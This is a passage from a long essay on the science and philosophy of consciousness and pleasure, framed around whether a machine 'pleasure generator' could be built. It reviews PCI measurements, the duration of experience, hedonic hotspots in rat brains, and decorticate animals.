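2. M therefore makes the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people.
3. So any system with M is conscious, and any system without M is not.

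The second step already requires researchers to exclude the preconditions and consequences of experience. The third requires much more, because a comparison within one person cancels out everything that the two kinds of trial have in common. When a participant in the masking experiment misses a digit, she is still awake, her brainstem is working, her neurons are alive and she is conscious of the rest of the room. Any of these might be necessary for experience, but the comparison could not show it. For example, if Seth is right that only living things can be conscious, masking data could not reveal it. The absence of M in another system would also prove little, since M might be only the human mechanism for experience.

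Workspace theorists have faced this worry as the within/between objection, but it applies to any marker that researchers find by comparing one person's states. Researchers could justify applying such a marker to other people or systems with a theory that explains why M produces experience and what else M needs to do so. Similarity to the people studied can support the inference but not settle it. A person with brain damage has the same kind of neurons and much of the same anatomy as those people, so the inference is much safer for her than for a chip.

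### An echo in an injured brain

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, a condition called unresponsive wakefulness. Others are minimally conscious and may, for instance, follow a moving object with their eyes. Patients in either group may be unable to hear an instruction or move in reply, so a lack of response is weak evidence that they are unconscious. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review, explains that the magnetic pulses used in research on integrated information theory are useful for assessing these patients because they don't require working senses, movement or cooperation.

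The perturbational complexity index turns the response to such a pulse into a number. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation:

1. Electrodes on the scalp record about 300 milliseconds of activity after the pulse.
2. A model estimates where in the cortex the activity occurred. A statistical test then fills in a grid of places and times, with a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
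3. A compression algorithm measures how much information it takes to describe the grid, and the researchers normalise the result.

A purely local response leaves a grid of mostly zeros, which compresses well. If the whole cortex responded in unison, the grid would be repetitive and would also compress well. A repetitive sequence such as 0101010101010101 can be written as "01" eight times, while 0110100010111001 has no such short description. The index is high only when activity spreads widely and differs from place to place. According to the same paper, unresponsive patients typically score between 0.19 and 0.31 and minimally conscious patients between 0.32 and 0.49.

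*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a test on 24 patients. Eleven of the twelve minimally conscious patients scored above a cutoff from earlier research, as did four of the eleven unresponsive ones. The researchers suggest that these four may have a hidden capacity for consciousness. The suggestion is reasonable and could change how doctors treat them, but the score alone cannot confirm it. If a patient never recovers enough to describe the period when she was unresponsive, no one will learn whether her high score meant that she was conscious or only that her cortex could still produce complicated responses.

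Researchers set the cutoff using people who can communicate, by comparing their brain responses when awake with those in states such as deep sleep and anaesthesia. They count dreaming as conscious even though dreamers are unresponsive, because people describe their dreams after waking. The cutoff is harder to justify for a pleasure generator than for an injured human brain. A generator might settle into one simple state and score close to zero, while a complicated circuit that feels nothing might score highly. The index also doesn't measure valence.

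### Cortex cut off inside the skull

Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have created something closer to a pleasure generator as a side effect. In a hemispherotomy, they cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave it in place with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and can talk using the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex is alive, but it receives almost no sensory input and cannot produce movement or report what, if anything, it feels.

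*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) found that cortex isolated by hemispherotomy keeps producing sleep-like slow waves while the patient is awake. An earlier brain-imaging study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), concluded that the isolated hemisphere has a lower level of consciousness. Large slow waves are typical of deep sleep, and people woken from deep sleep often say that they were experiencing nothing. This suggests that the isolated cortex also experiences little or nothing.

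This evidence also comes from sleepers' reports after they woke. Asking the patient wouldn't help, because the hemisphere that produces her answers has no access to what happens in the isolated one. If there were a faint, steady pleasure in the isolated cortex, she would still truthfully say that she noticed nothing.

Even if the inference is correct, it doesn't identify the cause. The isolated cortex has lost the systems that might use its states, which a workspace theorist would emphasise, but it has also lost the signals from deeper structures that normally help keep the cortex awake. Anyone building a pleasure generator from a piece of cortex might have to supply those signals. If activity like that of a waking brain then replaced the slow waves, the tissue would pass a test calibrated on people, but it still couldn't report whether it felt anything.

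## How long an experience must last

A machine built to generate pleasure would have to run for at least as long as the shortest possible experience of pleasure. If that is half a second, a machine that ran for less time would feel nothing, even if it had all the right parts, whereas if a microsecond is enough, an engineer could switch the machine off almost at once.

Psychologists have timed perception for more than a century, but their figures refer to four different quantities. When a camera flash goes off in a dark room, the light lasts about a millisecond, and the person sees it after a delay while the brain processes it. The experience of the flash lasts for some time, and the flash may seem to last for a different length of time. The engineer mainly needs to know how long the experience itself lasts, which is the hardest of the four to measure.

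### Short stimuli and longer experiences

A very short stimulus can produce a much longer experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness*, a one-millisecond flash stays visible for 100 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the type of flash and how well the eye has adapted. Di Lollo (2000) points out that shorter stimuli stay visible longer after they end, and that the effect nearly disappears for stimuli longer than about 100 milliseconds.

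Robert Efron tried to measure the shortest possible perception. As Penner (1975), in *The perception of offset*, explains, Efron played a burst of noise into one ear and a half-second tone into the other. Participants adjusted the tone until it seemed to start just as the noise stopped. For bursts shorter than about 130 milliseconds, the gap between the real end of the noise and the start of the tone was

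gap = 130 − length of the burst.

A 30-millisecond burst and a 100-millisecond burst both seemed to end 130 milliseconds after they began. Efron concluded that the shortest perception lasts between 120 and 170 milliseconds in hearing and between 120 and 240 milliseconds in vision.

Penner repeated the experiment and got different results. Under Efron's formula, the gap should shrink by one millisecond for every millisecond added to the burst. It shrank by 0.64 milliseconds for one of Penner's participants and by only 0.02 for another. Penner explained this by proposing that the brain's response to a brief sound builds up, holds steady and then fades. Someone who listens for the first sign of fading will reproduce Efron's result, while someone who waits until the sound has almost gone will report a nearly constant gap. In this model, the whole response lasts 160 milliseconds for a 30-millisecond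 burst and 230 for a 100-millisecond burst. The effect of a short sound still outlasts the sound, but there is no single minimum duration, and nobody can say at what point in the fading the experience stops. Weichselgartner and Sperling (1985) similarly criticized studies of vision for timing when a stimulus seemed to begin and end without describing how its visibility rose and fell in between.

Asking people how long something seemed to last doesn't help establish how long an experience must last. Ernst Mach observed that stimuli of 40 milliseconds or less seem to take no time, although the experience of them presumably does. Changing stimuli also seem to last longer than they do, an effect that *How Long Depends on How Fast* (Herbst, Javadi and colleagues, 2013) examines using flickering lights.

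### The delay before an experience

Benjamin Libet stimulated the brains of patients during neurosurgery. He found that a train of weak pulses to the area of cortex that handles touch had to continue for about half a second before a patient felt anything, and he concluded that a stimulus typically takes that long to become conscious. Other researchers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Pockett thinks that complicated judgements can take half a second but that basic sensations need only 50 to 80 milliseconds. Even if Libet was right, he measured the delay before a feeling began, and the feeling itself might have been much shorter.

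Experiments on feature fusion suggest that the delay can be long even for simple stimuli. If a red disc appears for a few milliseconds and a green one immediately replaces it, people see a single yellow disc. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) describes a version that uses verniers, which are pairs of vertical bars with the lower bar shifted slightly left or right. Two verniers with opposite shifts appeared one after the other, for 60 milliseconds in all, and people saw one vernier whose shift combined the two. Up to 400 milliseconds after the verniers appeared, a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex could still bias the shift people saw towards that of the first or the second vernier. Herzog and colleagues infer that the brain was still combining the shifts unconsciously and that people saw no shift until it had finished.

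They also treat 400 milliseconds as a lower limit on how long a percept lasts in this experiment. This doesn't follow, because a percept could take longer to form than it lasts. Their model leaves open whether a percept lasts until the next one replaces it or exists only for a moment.

### Windows of several hundred milliseconds

The best evidence for long windows comes from a display called sequential metacontrast. A vertical line appears for 20 milliseconds, followed by pairs of lines further and further from the centre, so that people see two streams moving apart. People don't see the first line, but if its lower half is shifted to one side, every later line seems to have the same shift.

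In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) added a second line with the opposite shift. When the second line came 290 milliseconds after the first, the shifts cancelled out, and none of the ten participants could report the first shift even when they knew about it and tried. At 450 milliseconds, about half still couldn't. At 570 milliseconds, the shifts no longer combined.

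A gradual blending of nearby events might explain this, so the experimenters tried three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two combined, but the third stayed separate, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. This suggests that one window had closed and another had opened. The first window also seems to start with the display rather than with the first shift, because people could still report the shifts at 330 and 490 milliseconds separately when the first line was straight.

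Once a window of unconscious processing has started, it is hard to end early. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that showing a ring in the middle of the stream didn't interrupt the window.

Recordings from the scalp also show two stages. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, recorded 18 participants watching a shorter stream. A computer program could detect each shift from activity at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after the shift appeared, even when two shifts cancelled each other out. A later pattern, further forward on the scalp, differed between correct and incorrect reports from about half a second after the stream began. Menétrey and colleagues caution that this later pattern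 might reflect the decision about what to report, and that a brain signal need not occur at the same time as the experience.

### The case for continuous perception

The simplest interpretation of these results is that people perceive the world in separate moments, each produced by a few hundred milliseconds of unconscious processing, but many researchers think perception is continuous. Efron found that once a perception exceeds its minimum length, its duration increases smoothly, whereas it would increase in jumps if experience came in frames of equal length. People can also detect motion between stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart, which a camera taking a picture every 40 milliseconds would miss.

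Herzog and colleagues can accept both findings because they don't think the moments have equal lengths. In their model, unconscious detectors follow events closely and attach labels to them, including one for duration. A line shown for 50 milliseconds gets the label "50 milliseconds", and the person becomes conscious of this along with the line's colour and angle. The label can take any value, however few moments of experience there are. They also argue that perception isn't continuous, because people see one vernier that doesn't change. If perception were continuous, people would see the first vernier's shift, then a mixture, then the second shift.

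This argument works only if people remember what they saw. In an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit, an experimenter taps someone five times on the wrist, five times 10 centimetres up the arm and five times 20 centimetres up, and the taps seem to hop along the arm. The second tap seems to land above the wrist, but it would have seemed to land at the wrist if the taps had stopped after five. Rick Grush thinks that the person does feel the second tap at the wrist, then forgets this within a fraction of a second and has a revised experience of the whole series. Someone who sees a fused vernier might similarly have seen the first shift and forgotten it.

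If so, some experiences are far shorter than the window but leave nothing to report. This matters more for the pleasure generator than for people, because the experiments measure how long it takes to form a percept that someone can remember and describe, and the generator doesn't remember or describe anything.

### What the theories require

Workspace theorists treat the slowness as part of how consciousness works in the brain. *Time consciousness* quotes a statement of the theory according to which activity in the first 200 to 300 milliseconds, before ignition, is entirely unconscious. Conscious perception then integrates information over about 100 milliseconds or more, in states that are "slow, global, and transiently stable". Some older models identify conscious states with resonances that take a few hundred milliseconds to settle. In their paper on small networks, Herzog and colleagues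 write that a single neuron loses its input too quickly to bridge such a delay, so feedback has to maintain the input.

Most of this time is preparation. An engineer could skip the competition that normally leads up to the ignited or resonant state by starting a generator in that state. If the theory requires other systems to receive the state, she would still have to hold it long enough for them to do so, but the theory gives no estimate of how long that would take in a machine.

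Integrated information theory gives a more definite answer: a system is conscious at the time step for which phi is highest. Suppose that in the ring of two units, each copies the other once a millisecond. With a step of one millisecond, phi is 2. After two milliseconds, each unit is back in its own earlier state, so if a calculation simply treated two milliseconds as one step, neither unit would appear to influence the other, and phi would be 0. According to the theory, the ring would therefore be conscious in steps of one millisecond. Supporters expect phi for the human cortex to peak at steps about as long as a human moment of experience, but nobody has been able to calculate it.

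### Whether an experience has shorter experiences as parts

Philosophers disagree about whether a half-second experience consists of shorter ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness*, extensional theories hold that episodes of experience themselves take time and can therefore include change. On these theories, someone who hears two knocks has an experience whose earlier part is of the first knock and later part is of the second. On retentional theories, a momentary or very brief state represents the whole sequence, including what has just happened.

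Geoffrey Lee defends a third position, atomism, in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*. He argues from how the brain represents time that these experiences are atoms with no temporal structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, atomists accept that an experience can take a short time, because neural processes do, but they don't explain the experience of succession in terms of shorter experiences inside it.

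A single frozen state could mean either one instant of a generator's existence or a state that lasts but never changes. On a strictly momentary retentional theory, one instant could be a complete experience of pleasure, and the pleasure could even seem to have been going on for some time. An atomist would probably say that an instant is too short if the process that realises the experience takes longer. But an unchanging process could be enough, because an atom of experience doesn't need any internal change. On an extensional theory, an instant is not an experience in its own right, but an unchanging state that lasted half a second could be an experience of steady pleasure.

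Extensional theorists differ over what would happen if the machine stopped sooner. If long experiences are built from short ones, a generator that ran for 10 milliseconds might have a short experience. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, denies that they are built this way. He develops Barry Dainton's view that consciousness extends over about half a second, and argues that these stretches are more basic than the instants within them, so what someone experiences at an instant depends on the surrounding stretch. He uses this to explain the cutaneous rabbit without a delay or forgetting, since there is no fact about how the second tap feels that is independent of the taps that follow. On this view, a generator that ran for only 10 milliseconds probably wouldn't feel anything, because its states wouldn't belong to a longer stretch of experience.

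Phillips also thinks that experiences share the time structure of what they seem to present. If someone experiences an event as lasting two seconds, her experience must last two seconds. Retentional theories don't require this, so an engineer might try to give a one-millisecond state the content of an hour of bliss. Even if that worked, it is unclear whether the state would contain any more pleasure than one that seemed to last a moment.

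### A generator that runs 10,000 times faster

Suppose that a human experience needs 400 milliseconds. This might be because neurons are slow and certain steps have to happen in a certain order. A machine that went through the same steps 10,000 times faster would then need

400 milliseconds / 10,000 = 0.04 milliseconds,

or 40 microseconds. But the requirement might be for physical time, in which case the machine would still need 400 milliseconds. In that time it could do everything that a brain does in 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

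Most functional theories imply that a minimum of 400 milliseconds would fall to 40 microseconds in a machine running 10,000 times faster. Workspace and higher-order theories define a conscious state by its relations to other states, and these stay the same if everything speeds up together. Integrated information theory has the same implication if the hardware keeps the same causal structure, since only the length of each time step would change. Physical time matters more on theories that identify experience with a physical process at a particular rate. If consciousness required electrical activity at 40 cycles per second, the faster machine would run at 400,000 cycles per second and might feel nothing. A biological theory such as Seth's doesn't set a minimum in milliseconds, but living cells presumably couldn't run 10,000 times faster and so couldn't reach the shorter time. Phillips's view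 is compatible with either duration. He doubts that experience presents absolute durations such as two seconds, and relative durations would stay the same at the higher speed.

On the physical reading, a person running on the fast machine could eat a peach, praise it and talk about something else for an hour by her own clock before 400 milliseconds had passed, and so before her first experience of the peach was complete. This makes the physical reading hard to believe, but her reports don't refute it, because a fast machine that felt nothing would give the same reports.

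Human evidence gives some support to the idea that the window's length depends on processing. It differs between people, and *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration* reports that it depends on how much the brain has to process. Herzog and colleagues also cite evidence that it is much longer in people with schizophrenia. But all these people have neurons that work at roughly the same speed. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues found windows of about 290 to 450 milliseconds, less than a twofold difference, so applying the result to a machine 10,000 times faster is a very large extrapolation.

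An engineer who accepted the shorter time could fit 25,000 windows into a second, while a brain fits two or three. Whether that would produce 10,000 times as much pleasure depends on whether pleasure adds up over clock time or over completed experiences.

### Whether pleasantness takes longer

The experiments on fusion, persistence and windows used lines, discs, noises and taps, and participants reported colours, directions and times. None of them measured pleasure, so they are at best indirect evidence about how long a pleasant experience must last.

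Pleasantness may well take longer to arise than bare perception. If the brain has to identify a taste before evaluating it, the pleasure will begin after the taste does. But this is again a delay before the pleasure begins, and the pleasure itself might still be brief. An engineer who could set the evaluated state directly would avoid the delay.

Some theories of pleasure seem to require extra time. If happiness is a prediction error, as Daswani and Leike propose, at least one time step must pass. If pleasure consists in the command "More of me!", there must be a later moment in which something could obey it. If pleasure is simply a way of feeling, a pleasant experience could be as short as any other.

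Different pleasures might also have different minimum durations. Viera (2019), in *The fragmentary model of temporal experience and the mirroring constraint*, argues that neither atomism nor extensionalism is true of temporal experience in general. Enjoying a melody plausibly requires several notes, or at least a state that represents them, and relief requires some trace of what came before. Enjoying the sweetness of a peach seems to require neither, so it is a better model for engineering the shortest possible pleasure.

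Researchers could get more direct evidence by adapting the fusion experiments to present a pleasant and an unpleasant stimulus in quick succession and ask whether people had two separate feelings or a single mixed one. The longest gap that still produced a mixed feeling would give an integration window for valence, but not the minimum duration of a pleasure, because people might have had separate feelings and forgotten this by the time they answered.

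## Brain circuits that generate pleasure reactions

Most of what researchers know about how brains produce pleasure comes from rats. Because rats can't say what they feel, experimenters inject a drug into a rat's brain and count how often the rat licks its lips at sugar water. In some patches of tissue about a cubic millimetre in size, a drug can triple this "liking" reaction. If the reaction is a good guide to pleasure, an engineer might need to copy very little of the brain to produce pleasure.

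### Reading a rat's face

How much a rat eats is a poor guide to how much it enjoys its food, since a rat that eats less after an operation may just have stopped approaching food. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalls that he and Ralph Norgren wanted a method that could tell such explanations apart. In their taste reactivity test, a tube carries a solution straight into the rat's mouth. In the version that *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* describes, a camera films the rat's face from below, and an observer who doesn't know which drug the rat received sorts its movements frame by frame:

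- **"Liking":** rhythmic tongue protrusions, tongue protrusions to the side, and paw licking.
- **"Disgust":** gapes, head shakes, face washing, flailing forelimbs, and rubbing the chin.
- **Neutral:** ordinary mouth movements, grooming, and letting the liquid drip out.

Sugar mostly produces "liking" and bitter quinine produces "disgust". In *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats*, stronger sugar solutions produced more tongue protrusions, and quinine produced none.

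These reactions are more than a part of swallowing. As Berridge and Kringelbach point out, drugs that block dopamine can make a rat eat less without reducing its "liking" reactions. A full rat also shows less "liking" for the same sugar than a hungry one, and a rat that has learned to associate a taste with illness may gape at it. The reaction therefore depends on the taste's current value to the rat as well as its sweetness. *Taste reactivity in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* notes, however, that the effect of hunger varies with the rat's stage in its pattern of meals and with whether the taste is attractive or aversive.

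### Reactions without a forebrain

Rats can lick their lips without input from the forebrain, which makes up most of the brain. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren compared twelve intact rats with ten decerebrate rats, in which a cut through the midbrain had removed the influence of the whole forebrain. The decerebrate rats' only spontaneous behavior was grooming, but they reacted to tastes much as the intact rats did.

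In Grill and Norgren's *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, decerebrate rats that had gone without food accepted a taste they had rejected when full. However, they did not learn to reject a taste that had made them ill (bait shyness). The brainstem could adjust the reaction to the body's present state, but this kind of learning apparently needed the forebrain.

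Another ten rats kept the thalamus and hypothalamus but lost the rest of the forebrain. They had more brain left than the decerebrate rats, yet they showed only rejection, whatever the taste. Berridge and Kringelbach's explanation is that the ventral pallidum, a forebrain structure, normally restrains disgust circuits. These rats had lost the ventral pallidum but kept the circuits, while the decerebrate rats had lost both.

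Before anyone tested taste reactions in rats, Jacob Steiner observed that healthy human newborns licked their lips at sugar and grimaced at bitter tastes on their first day of life. Infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the forebrain, reacted the same way. They lacked the structures that normally bring such reactions under the control of experience.

Berridge and Kringelbach deny that "liking" expressions are mere reflexes, because the forebrain controls them in an intact animal. This is a good reason to use a normal rat's facial expressions to measure how its forebrain evaluates a taste, but it gives us no reason to think that a decerebrate rat enjoys sugar. Either the brainstem can feel pleasure without the forebrain, or the movements can happen without pleasure, and we can't tell which from the movements alone.

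### Hotspots and coldspots

To find out which parts of the forebrain control the reaction, Kent Berridge and his colleagues inject tiny amounts of a drug at different sites and then give the rat sugar. They often use DAMGO, which activates the same type of opioid receptor as morphine. A drug can spread from the injection site, so they also stain brain slices for Fos, a protein that many neurons produce when they become active. The stain shows roughly how far the drug's effect reached.

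The best-known "hedonic hotspot" is in the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front of the brain. It occupies about one cubic millimetre, a tenth of the whole accumbens, in the upper front part of a region called the medial shell. At some sites in the hotspot, opioid drugs more than tripled the number of "liking" reactions to the same sugar. In a coldspot further back, the same drugs cut the reactions by about half.

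*Hedonic Hot Spots in the Brain* (Peciña, Smith and Berridge, 2006) describes another hotspot, of 0.84 cubic millimetres, at the rear of the ventral pallidum. DAMGO nearly doubled "liking" there but suppressed it further forward. Researchers have also found hotspots in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, in the insula, a fold of cortex deeper in, and in the brainstem. If hotspots scale with brain size, a human one would occupy about a cubic centimetre.

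DAMGO makes rats eat more throughout the medial shell, a volume of about 2.87 cubic millimetres that includes the coldspot. In most of this volume, the drug makes rats "want" food more without making them "like" it more.

A hotspot seems to amplify a reaction without being able to start one. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) maps a new hotspot in a structure next to the accumbens. In 13 rats, DAMGO injections there raised the number of "liking" reactions to 173 per cent of the usual level, while injections further to the side reduced it to 61 per cent. The rats showed no "liking" reactions after the injection but before any sugar arrived, so an isolated hotspot with no taste input would have nothing to amplify.

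Hotspots also depend on each other. If researchers block the opioid receptors in either the accumbens hotspot or the pallidal one, stimulating the other no longer increases "liking". The type of receptor matters too, since stimulating dopamine receptors in the accumbens hotspot makes rats eat more but leaves "liking" unchanged.

The same brain tissue can have positive or negative effects depending on the animal's surroundings. Injections that blocked certain glutamate receptors in the medial shell made rats eat eagerly when given near the front and show fear when given near the back. At many sites in between, the same injection produced eating in a quiet, familiar room and fear under bright lights and loud rock music. These experiments measured "wanting" and fear, not "liking", but they suggest that tissue copied for its positive effects might not keep them outside the original brain.

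Only some of the brain sites that can increase "liking" are necessary for it. Damage to the accumbens hotspot doesn't reduce normal "liking", but damage to the pallidal hotspot replaces it with disgust, even for sugar. Yet the decerebrate rats "liked" sugar with no working connection to the pallidum, so the pallidum seems to be necessary only when the disgust circuits it restrains are still in place. The list of hotspots is probably incomplete, since *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports weaker "liking" after damage to the subthalamic nucleus, which is not one of the established hotspots.

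### Dopamine and the pleasure electrodes

Rats with only about 1 per cent of their usual dopamine still show normal "liking" in the taste reactivity test. This is evidence against the neuroscientist Roy Wise's 1980 proposal that dopamine turns sensations into pleasure.

Human ratings also suggest that dopamine doesn't cause pleasure, and they are important because they concern felt pleasure. People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine but rate sweet tastes as just as pleasant as other people do. Drugs that suppress dopamine can make people want cocaine less without making it less enjoyable, and L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, doesn't increase ratings of pleasure. Wise later gave up his hypothesis that dopamine causes pleasure.

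Cocaine raises dopamine and is very pleasant, which seems to favour Wise's original view. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the drug also triggers the release of the brain's own opioids, which might act on hotspots. They also suggest that people may mistake intense "wanting" for pleasure, because it makes everything around them seem attractive. The second suggestion is problematic because someone who feels euphoric is surely having a pleasant experience, whatever caused it.

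The most famous evidence for a pleasure centre came from James Olds and Peter Milner. In the 1950s, they found that rats would work to stimulate electrodes in their own brains, and that hungry rats would often ignore food to keep doing so. However, lever pressing alone doesn't show that the stimulation is pleasant. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a typical site for such electrodes, rats ate at least four times as much as usual. But their "liking" reactions to sugar didn't increase, and they sometimes gaped at it as if it were bitter.

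This result doesn't rule out that the current felt good, so Berridge and Kringelbach also looked at patients. The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported that brain stimulation gave a man known as B-19 feelings of pleasure and warmth, and that B-19 eagerly pressed the button that delivered it. Berridge and Kringelbach object that the stimulation mostly seemed to make him want sex and more stimulation. They also object that Heath never quoted him as calling it pleasurable, though a missing quotation is weak evidence against Heath's account.

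More recent patients, who had electrodes implanted in the accumbens to treat depression, provide better evidence. They usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. When doctors switched it on, one man suddenly planned a visit to Cologne Cathedral, and a woman said she would like to take up bowling again. The doctors found no effect on "liking". Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most such electrodes produce "wanting", though some may produce pleasure.

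### Unfelt "liking" in people

Berridge and Winkielman (2003) argue in *What is an unconscious emotion* that people can have a positive reaction without being aware of any feeling. The main experiments behind this claim appear in Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*. Participants classified faces as male or female. Just before eight of these faces, they were shown a happy or angry face too briefly to notice. They then poured themselves an unfamiliar drink from a pitcher. People shown happy faces poured and drank more than those shown angry ones, especially if they were thirsty, but their reported moods did not differ.

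Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, repeated the procedure with 50 students. The emotional faces lasted 10 milliseconds for some participants and a clearly visible 200 milliseconds for others. Each student went through blocks of happy and angry faces and had a drink after each block:

| Average result | Happy, 10 ms | Angry, 10 ms | Happy, 200 ms | Angry, 200 ms |
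|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink poured (grams) | 49 | 44 | 57 | 46 |
| Drink consumed (grams) | 34 | 27 | 41 | 32 |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.79 |

With both durations combined, the difference in drinking was barely statistically significant, and the difference in pouring was not significant. Mood was, if anything, slightly worse after happy faces.

Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion that the faces had no effect on feelings "very tentative", because failing to detect a change in a small sample doesn't show that there was none. A single question about mood might also miss a slight or short-lived feeling. To check that the brief faces were subliminal, they asked participants about them at the end and replaced five who said they had seen them, but others may have glimpsed a face and forgotten it by then. This matters less than the limits of the mood ratings, because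 an unseen face could still cause a feeling.

In *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, Zhang and Winkielman (2026) suggest that the faces may instead have made the drink itself seem better. Participants would then have felt the reaction consciously, but as an appealing quality of the drink rather than a change in their mood. The 2018 results give this explanation little support because the faces didn't change participants' ratings of how delicious the drink was, though those ratings might also have missed a small effect. Zhang and Winkielman say that strong claims about unconscious reactions need careful measurement and replication.

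I think the most serious problem is that the experiments measured how much people drank. Grill and Norgren developed their test because intake is a poor measure of enjoyment, and rats often eat more without any increase in "liking". The effect was also stronger in thirsty people, which suggests a change in motivation. Unless the happy faces also changed people's reactions to the taste, the experiments are better evidence for unfelt "wanting" than for unfelt "liking".

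### Copying a hotspot

An accumbens hotspot kept alive in a dish would have no signal to amplify and no connection to the pallidum. Adding the pallidum, a source of taste signals and the brainstem circuits for licking would provide all the known machinery for a strong "liking" reaction, but Berridge and Kringelbach say that a conscious feeling of pleasure "may require additional neural mechanisms".

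One place to look for circuits that generate pleasure reactions is the middle front part of the orbitofrontal cortex. When people eat one food until they are full, activity there falls along with their ratings of how pleasant it tastes, although the taste hasn't changed. The activity therefore follows pleasantness more closely than sweetness. But it could be a result of the pleasure rather than its cause, and the brain might use this activity for memory or decisions.

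Cases of brain damage suggest that this region isn't necessary for pleasure. Surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of lobotomies, and the patients seem to have kept most of their pleasures. Another patient, who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex and much else, still said, "I have a strong feeling of happiness". Perhaps other parts of the cortex can take over, or perhaps structures below the cortex produce the feeling. A patient who still reacted normally to sugar but no longer found anything pleasant would be better evidence of what the engineer's machine lacked.

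## Animals and children without a cerebral cortex

Grill and Norgren's decerebrate rats had no working connection to the forebrain, so it is easy to doubt that they enjoyed the sugar they licked. A decorticate animal has lost only the cerebral cortex, the forebrain's outer layer. It keeps deeper structures such as the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, with their hotspots, and it can do far more than lick its lips. Some children are also born with little or no cortex, and many of their parents describe them as happy. If the parents are right, pleasure doesn't require a cortex. An engineer could then leave out a layer that accounts for about 75 per cent of a human brain's mass, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*

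### Merker's theory of the upper brainstem

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, begins with a box jellyfish. This predator's nerve net lets it turn when stimulated on one side, but Merker sees no reason to think it experiences anything. He bases this on its nervous system's lack of a particular arrangement, not on the system's small size or simplicity.

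The arrangement Merker proposes solves a problem that any animal with several needs faces. Suppose a deer is thirsty and tired, with a stream ahead of it and a sheltered thicket behind. It has to rank its needs, choose a target and choose a movement. These choices depend on each other, since a slightly thirsty deer might go to the stream if it is already running that way but not if it has to turn round. Merker calls this dependence the "selection triangle". To take advantage of it, a brain has to bring information about needs, targets and actions together in a common format.

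Merker proposes that vertebrates do this with a simulation in which a model of the body moves within a model of the world, and the animal's needs influence what the body does next. He holds that a brain with such a simulation is conscious, and that feelings become part of the simulation when they are relevant to the next action. For example, people breathe without noticing while their blood gases stay within normal limits, but they panic if something blocks the airway, because they must act urgently.

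He locates the simulation in the upper brainstem, by which he means the midbrain and the lower part of the region just in front of it. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines maps of what the animal sees, hears and touches, and helps select what it turns towards. The hypothalamus and the grey matter beneath the colliculus supply information about needs, and the basal ganglia supply information about actions. The cortex makes the contents of experience much richer, but it has to work through this region, because no nerve that controls movement starts above the midbrain.

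Part of Merker's evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who reported on 750 operations for epilepsy. The patients were awake under local anaesthetic, and they stayed conscious and kept talking while surgeons removed large pieces of cortex. But each patient still had plenty of cortex left, so the operations show only that no single removed piece was necessary for consciousness.

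Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, now also called unresponsive wakefulness. Merker argues that the damage also disrupts the brainstem, which had always received signals from the cortex. He cites an experiment in which removing the visual areas of one hemisphere makes a cat seem blind on the opposite side. If the surgeon then removes the superior colliculus on the undamaged side of the brain, the cat can again turn towards moving objects on the side where it seemed blind. Part of the original blindness must therefore have come from an imbalance in the intact brainstem. This is a good reason not to credit the cortex with every ability that disappears when it is damaged. But the experiment doesn't show that the cat regains visual experience, and the cat never recovers the ability to tell patterns apart.

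### Animals that have lost their cortex

*A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) covers more than a century of experiments on decorticate animals. The table combines Coppola's account with Merker's.

| Animals | Operation | Preserved behaviour | Losses and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn rats | Removal of the cortex | As adults they groom, mate and raise pups | Less skilled movement, no normal hoarding of food |
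| Adult rats | Removal of the cortex | Much the same range | Poorer maternal behaviour than in rats that had the operation at birth |
| Young cats | Removal of the cortex | Play, mating, care of kittens, learning to tell two sights apart in a maze | Differences in social behaviour that grew with time |
| Macaques about a year old | Removal of one hemisphere, then the other | The most active walked, swallowed food and made normal sounds | Little facial expression, early death, small remnants of cortex |
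| Adult macaques | Removal of the neocortex in stages | One of two could stand up and walk | Blindness, too little time to recover |

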